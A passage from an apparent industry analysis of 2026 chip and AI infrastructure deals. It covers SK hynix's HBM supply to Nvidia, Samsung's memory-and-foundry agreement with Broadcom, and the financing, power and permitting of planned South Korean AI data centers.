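The same DRAM makes at least 50% more of the shorter stacks, and 56% more once losses are included. Nvidia can therefore finish about 50% more GPUs, each with a third less memory. Total usable memory rises slightly, by about 4% in this example, because shorter stacks fail less often.

An eight-layer stack can be as fast as a twelve-layer one because it has the same number of data lines. But it holds less data, so a customer may have to spread a large AI model over more GPUs. The memory maker also needs 50% more base dies for the same amount of DRAM, and their supply could become another bottleneck.

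If each wafer gives 300 good chips, which is only a guess, 20,000 wafers a month at P&T6 would be enough for about 62,000 GPUs with twelve-layer stacks or 94,000 with eight-layer stacks.

SK hynix called the move to shorter stacks a prime example of demand overwhelming supply. The company has an interest in that explanation, since the alternative is that customers want less memory, but its figures, which put requests at twice its supply, support the claim. If those requests were all for twelve-layer stacks, and every customer switched to eight layers without ordering more stacks, requests would fall by a third, to about 1.3 times supply. SK hynix would still sell everything it could make, but it would lose some of its power to raise prices.

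Nvidia probably has other reasons besides the shortage. Wang's August article also mentions heat and packaging yields. Heat escapes less easily from a taller stack, and a defective stack can ruin an expensive processor once the two are joined.

SK hynix's supply plan also allows for customers moving directly from twelve-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E. That might reduce the memory per stack by less than the table suggests. The HBM4 standard already permits 4-gigabyte layers, and if HBM4E uses them, an eight-layer stack will hold 32 gigabytes, only 4 fewer than today's twelve-layer version.

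### Nvidia's other suppliers

Nvidia does not publish how it divides its HBM orders among SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. In June, Huang said that SK hynix had always been Nvidia's largest memory partner and would remain so (박, 2026, *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례*), but he did not give a percentage.

Customer rankings seem to support him. Nvidia was SK hynix's biggest customer in the first half of 2026 and was not among Samsung's top five, Tsai reports. But the rankings are weaker evidence about memory sales than they appear, because Samsung also sells phones and televisions, so a buyer has to spend more to rank among its largest customers.

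Across the whole HBM market, however, SK hynix's revenue lead over Samsung shrank from 37 percentage points to 17 between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Samsung wants to reach a 40% share, about the same as its share of DRAM as a whole, according to 고 (2026), in *HBM 시장 커지는데··· 삼성 40% '도전', SK하이닉스 선두 '수성'*. Before the summit, Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reported that Samsung could take the lead the following year. If Bernstein's third-quarter estimate is right, Samsung took the lead before 2027.

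Micron is smaller but growing quickly. *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026) reports that Micron made HBM from 40,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and planned to add up to 60,000 a month by the end of 2026. That is about three times what suppliers expect P&T6 to add. Mehrotra said in November that Micron had already sold 75% of its 2027 memory output.

SK hynix could lose some market share and still deliver what it promised Nvidia if the market grows fast enough. Huang's departure is a greater uncertainty. In November, Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. He had signed the July letters with Chey and publicly vouched for SK hynix. The equipment suppliers described the P&T6 expansion three days after he left, and the industry view in 권's report was that AMD and Broadcom would provide strong alternative demand if Nvidia's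 chip business ran into trouble. These suppliers profit from expansion, so they may be too optimistic. But SK hynix had settled its 2027 HBM volumes with its main customers before Huang left, so if his successor changes Nvidia's plans, orders for 2028 would probably be affected first.

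## Samsung and Broadcom: memory, chip manufacturing and packaging

Samsung's agreement with Broadcom is the smaller part of the $950 billion, but it covers more of the steps in making an AI chip than SK's partnerships do. Samsung would supply memory, manufacture chips that Broadcom designs, and package the two together. The companies published a total for the agreement but no breakdown. The only Broadcom product Samsung has named for its most advanced manufacturing process is a type of wireless chip.

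### Why Broadcom wants all three

Broadcom designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Its AI business is largely custom accelerators for cloud companies that want a processor suited to their own software instead of a general-purpose Nvidia GPU. The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* names Google and Meta as customers. Broadcom helps Google develop its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator that uses HBM, according to Financial News' *Samsung's unmatched strength in memory, foundry and packaging keeps winning new orders* (2026). Manufacturing Dive reports that in April Broadcom announced a partnership with Meta through 2029 to produce what would be the industry's first 2-nanometer AI accelerator.

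The company also sells networking chips, which carry data between the thousands of accelerators in a data center, and wireless chips for phones and other devices.

Broadcom would normally get an accelerator's processor, memory and packaging from at least two companies, with TSMC making the processor and a memory maker supplying the HBM. Samsung makes both processors and memory, and also packages them. According to *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 292조원 규모 반도체 파운드리·메모리 협력* (권, 2026), it plans to coordinate this work from the early stage, when engineers adapt a chip's design and the manufacturing process to each other, through to mass production. This could shorten development, and it would make clear who is responsible when a finished package fails, which separate suppliers can dispute for weeks.

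Samsung has a commercial reason to sell memory, chip manufacturing and packaging together. Its memory is scarce and very profitable, while its foundry has lost billions of dollars every year since 2022 (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*). A customer worried about memory supply might agree to place some manufacturing orders in return for a better place in the queue. Neither company has described the deal that way, but according to SK's chairman's account of their conversation, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was worried about memory.

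### What Samsung's release covers

Samsung's own press release is more cautious than much of the reporting based on it. The table compares the two.

| Part of the deal | Broadcom products named by Samsung | Details in other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, including HBM | Next-generation AI accelerators | HBM4 and HBM4E (Financial News, The Next Web) |
| Manufacturing at 2 nanometers and below | "Products, including" wireless broadband chips | AI chips as well (박, 장) |
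| Packaging based on the 2-nanometer process | AI and networking chips | AI accelerators (The Next Web) |
| Factory | None named | Pyeongtaek, South Korea (Financial News, The Next Web) |

The reports are probably right about the memory generations. Samsung was already shipping HBM4 and plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. An agreement that runs to 2030 may also cover HBM5, the generation after HBM4E, which Samsung's chip chief discussed with Nvidia in June.

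Samsung was more specific about products in a similar memorandum with AMD in March. Reuters' *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership* (2026) lists HBM4 for AMD's MI455X accelerator and ordinary DDR5 memory for AMD's sixth-generation EPYC server processors. Samsung and AMD agreed only to discuss foundry work. The Broadcom memorandum goes further on manufacturing, but Samsung didn't name any Broadcom accelerators when announcing it.

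Samsung's English release specifies "Wireless Broadband Communications" chips. Yang describes them as communications chips for high-speed data transfer, and 권's July article uses a similar phrase, which could also mean the switches that connect servers in a data center. Wireless chips are usually small and cheap compared with data center switches, so a large order would require a great many of them. Even if Samsung received $10 for each chip, it would have to make 2 billion of them to earn $20 billion, a tenth of the planned total.

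### Who would make the AI accelerators

According to several reports, Samsung will manufacture Broadcom's AI chips. *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung will use its 2-nanometer process for both communications and AI chips. Kim Yong-beom, the presidential policy chief, said the foundry part of the deal was for "AI chip production", according to 장 (2026), in *[속보] 靑 "삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 규모 메모리·파운드리 협력*. The Bloomberg story *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026) presents the entire sum as a contract to make chips.

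Samsung's release doesn't establish any of this. It mentions accelerators under memory, as the products that will use Samsung's HBM. Samsung could supply that memory even if TSMC made the processors.

The packaging plans are better evidence for the reports. Samsung says the collaboration is "expected to extend" to 2.3D and 2.5D packaging "built on Samsung's 2nm process" for AI and networking chips. That seems to require Samsung to make at least one of the chips in the package. But this work would come at a later stage, and Samsung's chip may not be the main one. Large accelerators increasingly combine several chips, so Samsung could make a smaller one that handles data traffic while TSMC makes the one that does the arithmetic.

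Samsung may therefore end up making AI chips for Broadcom, since the word "including" before the wireless chips doesn't rule out other kinds. But nothing in the release suggests that Broadcom has decided to move its main accelerators away from TSMC.

### Pyeongtaek or Texas

The memory will almost certainly come from South Korea, where Samsung makes its DRAM. Samsung has not publicly chosen between the two candidate locations for making the 2-nanometer chips.

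Financial News says Samsung will probably make Broadcom's next AI chips at Pyeongtaek, its site south of Seoul. The Next Web also names Pyeongtaek, but without the "probably". Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, instead links Broadcom's potential orders to Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, which is also due to make Tesla's AI5 chip. By late October, Samsung had started up the cleanroom of the first Taylor plant and begun moving in equipment.

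Texas could suit the wireless chips in particular. In July, Broadcom also signed a $30 billion deal with Apple for custom components and wireless technology. The companies said it would lead to more than 15 billion US-made chips. That averages less than $2 per chip, far too little for most to be 2-nanometer products, though a few could be. No public information links the Apple deal to Samsung's, so this is speculation.

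The choice of factory affects what the deal is worth to South Korea. A chip made in Taylor would add to Samsung's revenue but not to Korean exports, and the wages and much of the equipment spending would go to Texas.

### How much could be foundry work

Neither company has published a split between memory and foundry, but Samsung's third-quarter results make it fairly clear that memory has to be the larger part. 권's October article puts the chip division's revenue at 147.1 trillion won, of which memory brought in 140.7 trillion. That leaves 6.4 trillion won for the foundry and System LSI, the unit that designs Samsung's own processors. At the late-October exchange rate, annualized revenue was about $420 billion for memory and about $19 billion for the other two businesses together.

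The Broadcom deal averages $40 billion a year. The next table shows how three possible splits compare with those sales.

| Foundry and packaging share | Foundry and packaging per year | Compared with current non-memory chip sales | Memory per year | Compared with current memory sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 billion | 21% | $36 billion | 9% |
| 25% | $10 billion | 52% | $30 billion | 7% |
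| 50% | $20 billion | 105% | $20 billion | 5% |

An even split would require Samsung to more than double its non-memory chip business for one customer. Even the 10% case comes to $20 billion over five years, more than the $16.5 billion contract Samsung won from Tesla in 2025. Memory will probably make up most of the $200 billion, which it could do without changing Samsung's total sales very much.

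Bernstein estimates Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, or about $35 billion a year from all customers at that rate. That is slightly less than Broadcom alone would pay each year in the 10% case, so Samsung would need to expand HBM production considerably, raise its price, or sell Broadcom other memory as well.

Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters and reached 60% of its HBM sales. The company believes its share of the HBM market now matches its share of the DRAM market, a goal it had expected to reach later in the year. That is consistent with Bernstein's view that Samsung overtook SK hynix.

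Samsung said on its October 29 earnings call that customers had bought all of its 2027 HBM at the prices it wanted and were still asking for more. It did not name the customers. Broadcom may well be among them, but if it isn't, it will have trouble getting much HBM from Samsung before 2028. Samsung expects memory to remain short in 2028 too. One reason is that HBM4E and HBM5 use larger chips with more layers of metal wiring, so each factory makes fewer of them.

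Samsung had signed long-term memory agreements with ten large customers by then and was negotiating with ten more. It aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under such agreements. A memory supply agreement with Broadcom would fit that plan, and Samsung could sign one without reaching any agreement on foundry work.

The deal also makes sense only if Broadcom's AI sales keep rising quickly through 2030. Manufacturing Dive reports that Broadcom's second-quarter revenue was a record $22.2 billion, equivalent to about $89 billion a year. Paying Samsung $40 billion a year would take 45% of that, and Broadcom also has to pay TSMC and its own engineers.

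### Yields on the 2-nanometer process

"2 nanometers" is the name of a manufacturing generation, and no part of the chip has to be exactly that size. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power, but manufacturers need time to reduce defects. Samsung expected to begin making phone chips on the second version of its 2-nanometer process in the second half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

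Defects ruin a much larger share of large chips than of small ones. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is roughly e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. The table applies this formula to a wireless chip of half a square centimeter and an accelerator of 8 square centimeters, close to the largest chip a current machine can print in one exposure. The defect rates are invented for illustration.

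| Defects per cm² | Wireless chips without a defect | Accelerators without a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 9% |

Real accelerators do better than this because designers include spare circuits, so Broadcom could still sell many chips that have a defect. But the difference remains large, and a process that is good enough for wireless chips may waste most of the silicon used for accelerators. A wireless chip is therefore a sensible first product for a foundry that is still improving.

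Samsung was still working to improve its chip yields in the autumn. In August, *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported that the foundry was filling up but had not solved its yield problem. A month later, Samsung was trying to win back orders for some of Qualcomm's best phone processors, but the two companies had not agreed on price or resolved questions about yield (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist*). Liang wrote in October that yields and steady output at Samsung's Taylor plant would decide whether the company could turn large orders into a recovery.

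Samsung said on its October call that the 4-nanometer base dies for its HBM4 had reached the best yield in its foundry's history, although mass production had only recently begun. That directly helps the memory part of the Broadcom deal. It is weaker evidence about Samsung's 2-nanometer process, which uses a newer transistor design, and 권's account of the call includes no yield for that process.

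### Winning work from TSMC

According to The Next Web, Samsung has roughly 7% of the foundry market and TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. *이재용 '선밸리 영업' 통했나···삼성, 브로드컴과 '2나노 동맹'* (고, 2026) notes that Broadcom has depended heavily on TSMC. Meta's 2-nanometer accelerator, announced three months before the memorandum, is therefore probably a TSMC chip too.

Broadcom would have to redo much of the physical design of a finished TSMC chip to have Samsung make it, and then test the result, because each foundry has its own rules for laying out transistors and wires. An accelerator started for Samsung's process after the summit might not sell in volume until 2028 or 2029, which would leave it only two or three years to contribute to the $200 billion.

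Demand for TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity exceeds supply, which gives Samsung an opening, and Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer, according to Lee (2026) in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. Google could order from Samsung directly or through Broadcom, which works on Google's TPU.

Samsung told investors in October that it expected more than twice as many 2-nanometer projects in 2026 as in 2025. Its customers include Tesla, for the AI6 chip, and it was negotiating with Anthropic in July. Projects can range from small chips to large accelerators, so their number is a poor guide to revenue.

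By autumn, Samsung's foundry also expected demand for its processes of 8 nanometers and smaller to exceed capacity, so a large Broadcom order would need new production lines. The Taylor plant will provide some, and Samsung was considering more plants but had announced no sites or dates.

In June, Farooqui reported expectations that Samsung's foundry would make a profit by the third quarter. Samsung does not publish the foundry's results separately, but analysts estimated after the October call that the foundry and System LSI were both still losing money, even though the foundry's factories were full. The chip division as a whole made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won, or about $80 billion, in the third quarter. Samsung can afford to keep investing in the foundry, but with memory earning that much, it may prefer to build more memory lines.

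### Since the summit

Samsung and Broadcom do not appear to have agreed on a firm order since July. At the time of the summit, *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력* (조, 2026) reported that the companies were starting talks on a memory and foundry contract. Financial News reported industry speculation that a large order was imminent and that memory deliveries would begin soon.

Six days after the signing, Samsung's foundry executive Sukchae Kang said the company was in talks with Broadcom and other customers about several projects (Chen (2026), in *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks*). On October 20, Liang still called Broadcom's 2-nanometer orders "potential". 权's detailed summary of the third-quarter call, nine days later, does not mention Broadcom.

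Samsung's *ブロードコム社とメモリおよびファウンドリ技術分野で戦略的協業を拡大* (2026), a Japanese press release from August 28, is almost certainly a late translation of the July announcement with the wrong month, not a record of a second agreement. It gives August 25 as the date of signing but describes the same summit at The Midway, the same $200 billion and the same wireless chips.

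## The AI data centers planned in South Korea

Korean and American companies agreed to pursue AI data centers in South Korea with a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts, enough for roughly 2 million GPUs. SK Telecom, SK Group's mobile phone company, would build most of them, and Naver the rest. By December 2026, Naver had signed the contract that pays for its first 200 megawatts, and Nvidia had bought $1 billion of Naver's shares. SK Telecom had a building permit for part of one site, but in November it was still negotiating with possible customers for its much larger plans.

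### How the projects reach 5 gigawatts

Kim Yong-beom announced the total and four projects at his briefing after the summit. The Korea Herald reported exact sizes for only two of the projects and described the other two as "gigawatt-scale". The table compares a strict count with the one Kim's office probably used.

| Project | Announced size | Strict count | Probable official count |
|---|---|---|---|
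| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | 2 GW | 2 GW |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | 1 GW, possibly 2 or 3 | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services | "Gigawatt-scale" | – | 1 GW |
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield | 200 MW by 2028, 1 GW later | 0.2 GW | 1 GW |
| Total | | 3.2 GW | 5 GW |

The projects add up to 5 gigawatts only if Amazon's share is a full gigawatt and Naver reaches its long-term target. The government probably counted them this way, since the total is then exactly 5. But SK alone said in June that it would invest in 5 gigawatts by 2029, according to the science ministry's summary in 서's article, so the figure may partly come from that earlier plan.

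Adding the projects together also assumes that they are separate, but SK Telecom's three projects may overlap. Nvidia would supply equipment, while Anthropic needs computing power, so a single building could fulfill both agreements. If SK Telecom filled half of its Nvidia data centers with Anthropic's work, the official total would fall to 4 gigawatts. Amazon's project could also overlap with Anthropic's, since Amazon already provides Anthropic with computing power in the United States.

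Some of Naver's gigawatt may be outside South Korea. Naver plans to use its data center in Sejong, a city in the center of the country, as a base for sites at home and abroad, according to *엔비디아, 네이버 신주 인수대금 1조3412억원 납입⋯3대 주주로* (정, 2026).

### Two kilowatts per GPU

Naver's project is the only one of the four with both a power figure and a GPU count. NVIDIA estimates 100,000 GPUs for 200 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per GPU. Kim's total of 2 million GPUs for 5 gigawatts works out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. At Naver's rate, 5 gigawatts could power 2.5 million GPUs.

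Rounding could explain most of the difference. If the true figures were 4.6 gigawatts and 2.2 million GPUs, Kim could have rounded them to "about 5" and "roughly 2 million", and each GPU would need 2.1 kilowatts. The equipment may differ too. NAVER (2026) listed both Vera Rubin systems and the older Blackwell generation, which uses less power per GPU, for its project, while SK Telecom's project with Nvidia uses Vera Rubin.

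Third, some of the capacity may be for processors other than GPUs. Two million GPUs at 2 kilowatts each need 4 gigawatts, which leaves one gigawatt over. Amazon designs its own AI accelerators, called Trainium, and Anthropic uses them heavily, so either company might fill a Korean data center with those instead. That would explain the extra gigawatt, although it could also be a result of rounding.

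Either way, the 2 million is probably a conversion from the power figure and not a count of GPUs that anyone has ordered.

The same project gives a rough price for the whole program. Naver's $10 billion for 100,000 GPUs comes to $100,000 per GPU, including the building and other equipment. At that rate, the program's two million GPUs would cost $200 billion. At the project's cost per gigawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost $250 billion. At the summit, the companies named a funding source only for Naver's $10 billion, which is 4–5% of the estimated total.

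### SK Telecom and Nvidia: up to 2 gigawatts

SK Telecom would own and run these data centers, which Nvidia calls "AI factories", and sell their computing power as a cloud service. According to Nvidia's joint release with SK, the sites would use Nvidia's DSX design, a standard plan that covers the computers, the networks and equipment from partner companies. The customers would be businesses in South Korea and the wider Asia-Pacific region, but the release doesn't name any.

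Nvidia also promised SK Telecom priority access to Vera Rubin systems. That could be valuable while GPUs are scarce, because a cloud company without them has nothing to rent out. But priority access doesn't lower the price, and SK Telecom still has to fund the purchase.

The companies did not name a site at the summit. Three weeks earlier, SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, had presented plans for 1 gigawatt in Ulsan, an industrial port on the southeast coast, and more than 2 gigawatts in the southeast as a whole. He put the investment at about 140 trillion won, including foreign capital (서, 2026, *정재헌 SKT 대표 "영남권에 2GW 이상 AIDC 구축…140조원 투자*). The Nvidia project is about the same size, so much of it may be built in the southeast, although Anthropic and Amazon could be candidates for the same land.

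Jung's figure of 140 trillion won was roughly $95 billion at July exchange rates, or a little under $50 billion per gigawatt, about the same as Naver's project. The rough guess of $100 billion for SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts therefore looks about right, although the two companies may have used similar assumptions about the price of Nvidia's systems, so their estimates aren't fully independent.

The opening dates are harder to reconcile. According to the joint release, the first AI factory will open in 2027. But on November 4, SK Telecom's finance chief, Park Jong-seok, told investors that the company aimed to open its new AI data centers in stages from the second half of 2029, as 안 (2026) reported in *SKT "AIDC 2029년 가동 목표⋯5G SA는 12월 상용화"*.

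Both dates could be correct if the 2027 facility is small. SK Telecom has divided its data center business between two new companies. SK Horizon runs the existing data centers and is building about 180 megawatts of new ones in Ulsan and Seoul, according to *SKT 3Q 영업익 5523억·1040% ↑⋯"통신·AI 두 축으로 회복과 성장"* (안, 2026). SK Hyper is responsible for the gigawatt-scale sites, due from 2029.

About 100 of SK Horizon's 180 megawatts are in Ulsan, in a data center it is building with Amazon. That leaves about 80 megawatts in Seoul, or 4% of the 2 gigawatts, that could house Nvidia's first systems in 2027.

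If most of the capacity opens after mid-2029, the priority access to Vera Rubin will be worth much less, because Nvidia is already planning that generation's successor. SK Telecom would presumably rather buy whatever Nvidia is selling in 2029, but the published terms don't include priority access to those products.

### SK Telecom and Anthropic: 1 gigawatt, perhaps more

Anthropic accounts for 1 gigawatt of the total. Its memorandum with SK Telecom covers "investment cooperation", which could mean that Anthropic would rent the computing power, put money into the building, or both. Renting seems more likely, since Anthropic needs a lot of computing power and SK Telecom needs tenants. The companies have not announced a site, a type of processor or an opening date.

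The larger figures come from Kim's account of a private meeting between President Lee and Dario Amodei. Kim said that Anthropic's attitude was "The more, the better", and that he sensed capacity could reach 2 or even 3 gigawatts. Amodei reportedly called South Korea "the best place at present" for building an AI data center quickly. He also asked Lee for help with permits at the meeting, so he had good reason to sound enthusiastic. Going from 1 gigawatt to 3 would cost about another $100 billion, and nobody has announced who would provide the money.

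SK Telecom also owns part of Anthropic. It invested $100 million in 2023 and later raised its total commitment to about $200 million, according to *Anthropic's record IPO* (Lee, 2026). The stake was worth about $3.75 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading in November. As a shareholder, SK Telecom has better access to Anthropic than most data center landlords would. But the stake is too small to make Anthropic choose Ulsan over data centers elsewhere in the world.

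### SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services: beyond Ulsan

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would extend its partnership with SK Telecom from Ulsan to other major South Korean hubs. The stated aim is to secure gigawatt-scale computing capacity. AWS could be both a construction partner and the main customer, because it rents computing power to other businesses.

This is the vaguest of the four projects. The Korea Herald reported that SK and AWS had agreed to the expansion. But according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership*, SK reached agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic and only discussed the expansion with AWS, in a separate meeting. The Asia Business Daily's account is probably more accurate, since the science ministry's list of six signed agreements does not include AWS.

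AWS is still a more credible customer than the paperwork suggests, because it is the only one of SK Telecom's three American partners already building a data center in Korea with the company, and knows what building there costs. A full gigawatt would be ten times the size of that first project.

### SK Telecom's progress since July

In early July, SK Telecom (2026) announced that it would pursue up to 15 gigawatts of AI data centers, three times the total Kim presented later that month. It set up SK Hyper to develop them by 2035, and its board approved investing 750 billion won in the new company through 2030, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*.

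That is a little over $500 million, or about half a percent of the 140 trillion won planned for the southeast alone. It would not buy many GPUs, but SK Hyper doesn't need them yet. Its first tasks are to secure land, build substations and power lines, and sign up customers. SK Telecom can do this for a fairly small sum and then decide whether to go further.

By November 4, SK Hyper had obtained a building permit for part of the planned capacity in Ulsan and was discussing specific terms with three or four global operators. Park did not name the operators, but Anthropic and AWS are obvious candidates. The company was also trying to secure land and customers for several other possible sites.

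SK Telecom wants commitments for the first stage by mid-2027. That would leave two to two and a half years for permits and construction before the planned opening in the second half of 2029. According to 안's article on the company's results, SK Hyper will begin developing the infrastructure on its land once it has settled terms with customers. If those talks take six months longer than planned, the opening could easily slip into 2030.

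On this schedule, SK also has little chance of running 5 gigawatts of data centers by the end of 2029. It might have committed the investment by then, which would meet a looser reading of its June target.

Later in November, SK Telecom signed a partnership with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a Korean maker of power equipment, to secure supplies for large substations, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*. This was a sensible precaution because large transformers can take years to arrive. It also shows that SK Telecom was preparing seriously before it had a customer.

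### Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield

Naver's project is much smaller than SK Telecom's but much closer to completion. Naver is expanding its GAK Sejong data center, where the AI installation was already under construction in July, according to Kim's Edaily article *Naver, NVIDIA, and Brookfield to Invest $10 Billion* (2026). The installation Naver announced in June would draw 55 megawatts, and the new money is meant to raise this to 200 megawatts by 2028.

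The $10 billion funding package that Naver announced has two parts. Nvidia is paying $1 billion for new shares in Naver. Brookfield is paying up to $9 billion for the equipment, which will not appear as a purchase in Naver's accounts.

Brookfield is setting up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the assets of one project. According to *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business* (Nam, 2026), the vehicle will buy and own the GPUs and other data center equipment. A new Naver subsidiary will pay the vehicle usage fees to lease computing power, which it will sell to outside customers.

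The arrangement spares Naver from funding the whole $10 billion project itself, which would cost more than its total 2025 sales of 12.04 trillion won ($8.18 billion). Naver said in its release that it would fund "the remaining amount", but Brookfield's maximum of $9 billion and Nvidia's $1 billion would cover the full cost. Naver would have to add money only if Brookfield provided less than its maximum or if costs rose. In a sense Naver is already contributing, because it gave Nvidia a stake in the company in exchange for the $1 billion.

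The two investments also depended on each other:

| Date in 2026 | Brookfield | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| July 24–27 | Nonbinding term sheet for up to $9 billion | Agreement to buy 7.24 million new shares for $1 billion |
| October 27 | Contract signed | Condition for the investment met |
| November 6 | – | $1 billion paid in full for 6.56 million shares |

Nvidia required Naver to first secure at least $9 billion of computing infrastructure, excluding Nvidia's own money, according to NewsTomato's *네이버, 엔비디아에 1.48조 규모 유상증자* (2026). Until October, the entire $10 billion therefore depended on Brookfield's term sheet, which The Energy Mag's *NAVER, NVIDIA, and Brookfield to expand South Korea's AI infrastructure* describes as nonbinding. Naver and Brookfield signed the contract on October 27 (정, 2026, *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로*), three days before Nvidia's original payment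 deadline.

Nvidia's $1 billion bought about 9% fewer Naver shares than planned because the won strengthened between July and November while the price stayed at 204,500 won per share. Nvidia now owns roughly 4.1% of Naver instead of the planned 4.5%. It is still the third-largest shareholder, behind South Korea's National Pension Service and the asset manager BlackRock, and ahead of Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin.

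Much of Brookfield's money will go to Nvidia, which makes the GPUs. If the vehicle spends $1 billion of its $9 billion on Nvidia's products, Nvidia's revenue from the project will match its $1 billion investment in Naver. The vehicle will probably spend far more than that, and Nvidia's margins are high. Nvidia is in effect helping a customer to buy from it, so its investment is weaker evidence of outside confidence in Naver than the same sum would be from an investor with nothing to sell.

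The first 55 megawatts, enough for about 27,500 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each, are due to start operating in the first half of 2027. The full 200 megawatts would roughly double Naver's fleet, which has around 100,000 GPUs, according to 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 네이버 지분 4.5% 취득⋯"AI 인프라 사업 본격 확대"(종합)*. Naver's experience running that fleet is an advantage because keeping thousands of GPUs working together is difficult and failures are frequent.

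Naver still needs more customers to fill the machines. It plans to offer them to young AI companies in South Korea and the United States, and its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said in July that the company would move quickly to finish signing customers up. The less customers use the machines, the more Naver has to charge per hour to recover their cost. Suppose each GPU, with its share of the building, costs $100,000 and lasts five years. Naver would have to charge about $2.30 an hour if customers used it all the time, and $3.80 if they used it 60% of the time. These figures exclude interest, electricity and staff.

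The companies have not published the usage fees, which determine who would lose money on idle GPUs. If Naver owes a fixed fee, it carries most of the risk even though it doesn't own the equipment, but Brookfield shares the loss if the fee depends on use. An investor putting up $9 billion would normally insist on a nearly fixed fee.

Brookfield intends to continue the partnership in later phases, up to the full gigawatt, but its contract covers only the first 200 megawatts. The other 800 megawatts would cost about $40 billion at the same rate.

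### Power and permits

The planned sites' five gigawatts equals about 5% of South Korea's peak electricity demand of roughly 100 gigawatts. AI data centers run day and night, unlike the air conditioners that cause the summer peak. At full load, the planned sites would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 8% of the country's current consumption.

The grid also has to deliver that much electricity to a few individual sites. Power lines carry electricity at high voltage to keep the current manageable. At 345,000 volts, the voltage SK Telecom is preparing for, one gigawatt requires about 1,700 amperes in each wire of a standard three-phase line. At 22,900 volts, which South Korea uses for local distribution, it would require about 25,000 amperes, far more than ordinary lines can carry. So each gigawatt site needs its own large substation and a connection to the national transmission grid. SK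 Hyper can build the substation, but it can't strengthen the lines beyond it without the grid operator.

Ulsan is one of the better places in South Korea to try this. SK Group appears to have chosen it for the first project with AWS because SK Gas has a liquefied natural gas (LNG) power plant nearby, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*. LNG arrives extremely cold, and the data center can use that cold to cool its servers. There are also nuclear reactors on the same stretch of coast. But a power supply that easily covers 100 megawatts may not be enough for ten times as much, especially since Ulsan's refineries and car factories use the same grid.

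Naver has an easier task in Sejong because it is adding equipment at a data center that already has a grid connection. It needs another 145 megawatts by 2028 to complete the first phase. It will probably face the same problems as SK Telecom when it looks for the remaining 800 megawatts.

Amodei told Lee that "regulatory approvals are key" and asked for help getting them quickly. Lee replied, "Speed is one thing I'm known for." SK Hyper obtained its partial building permit in Ulsan within about four months of its founding, which suggests that local officials are cooperating. But for a project of this size, a building permit is normally easier to get than permission to draw a gigawatt from the grid. Grid permission depends on whether the capacity exists, so Lee can't speed it up much by pressing officials.

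### Money for SK Telecom's sites

SK Telecom can't pay for 2 gigawatts from its own earnings. It made an operating profit of 552.3 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, a good quarter. At that pace, the 140 trillion won cost equals 63 years of operating profit. Even if lenders and outside investors covered 80% of it, SK Telecom's share would equal more than twelve years of operating profit.

Park told investors that the company was considering both strategic investors, which have a business interest in the project, and financial ones. He described long-term customer contracts as an important basis for raising this money. Banks lend much more readily against 15 years of rent from a large tenant than against a forecast of demand for AI. SK Telecom therefore needs to sign customers before it can borrow, and a delay in signing them would delay the rest of the project.

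SK Telecom's order of events therefore differs from Naver's. Naver found an investor willing to buy the equipment before it had announced its customers, but it was asking for a tenth as much money as SK Telecom and already had a building. SK Telecom's sites are still mostly empty land.

SK Telecom could raise about 5 trillion won before tax by selling its entire Anthropic stake at the first-day price. That is nearly seven times what the board has approved for SK Hyper, but less than a fifth of SK Telecom's share in the example above. Park said whether to sell would depend partly on possible business with Anthropic, so SK Telecom may prefer to keep the shares while it is trying to sign Anthropic as a tenant.

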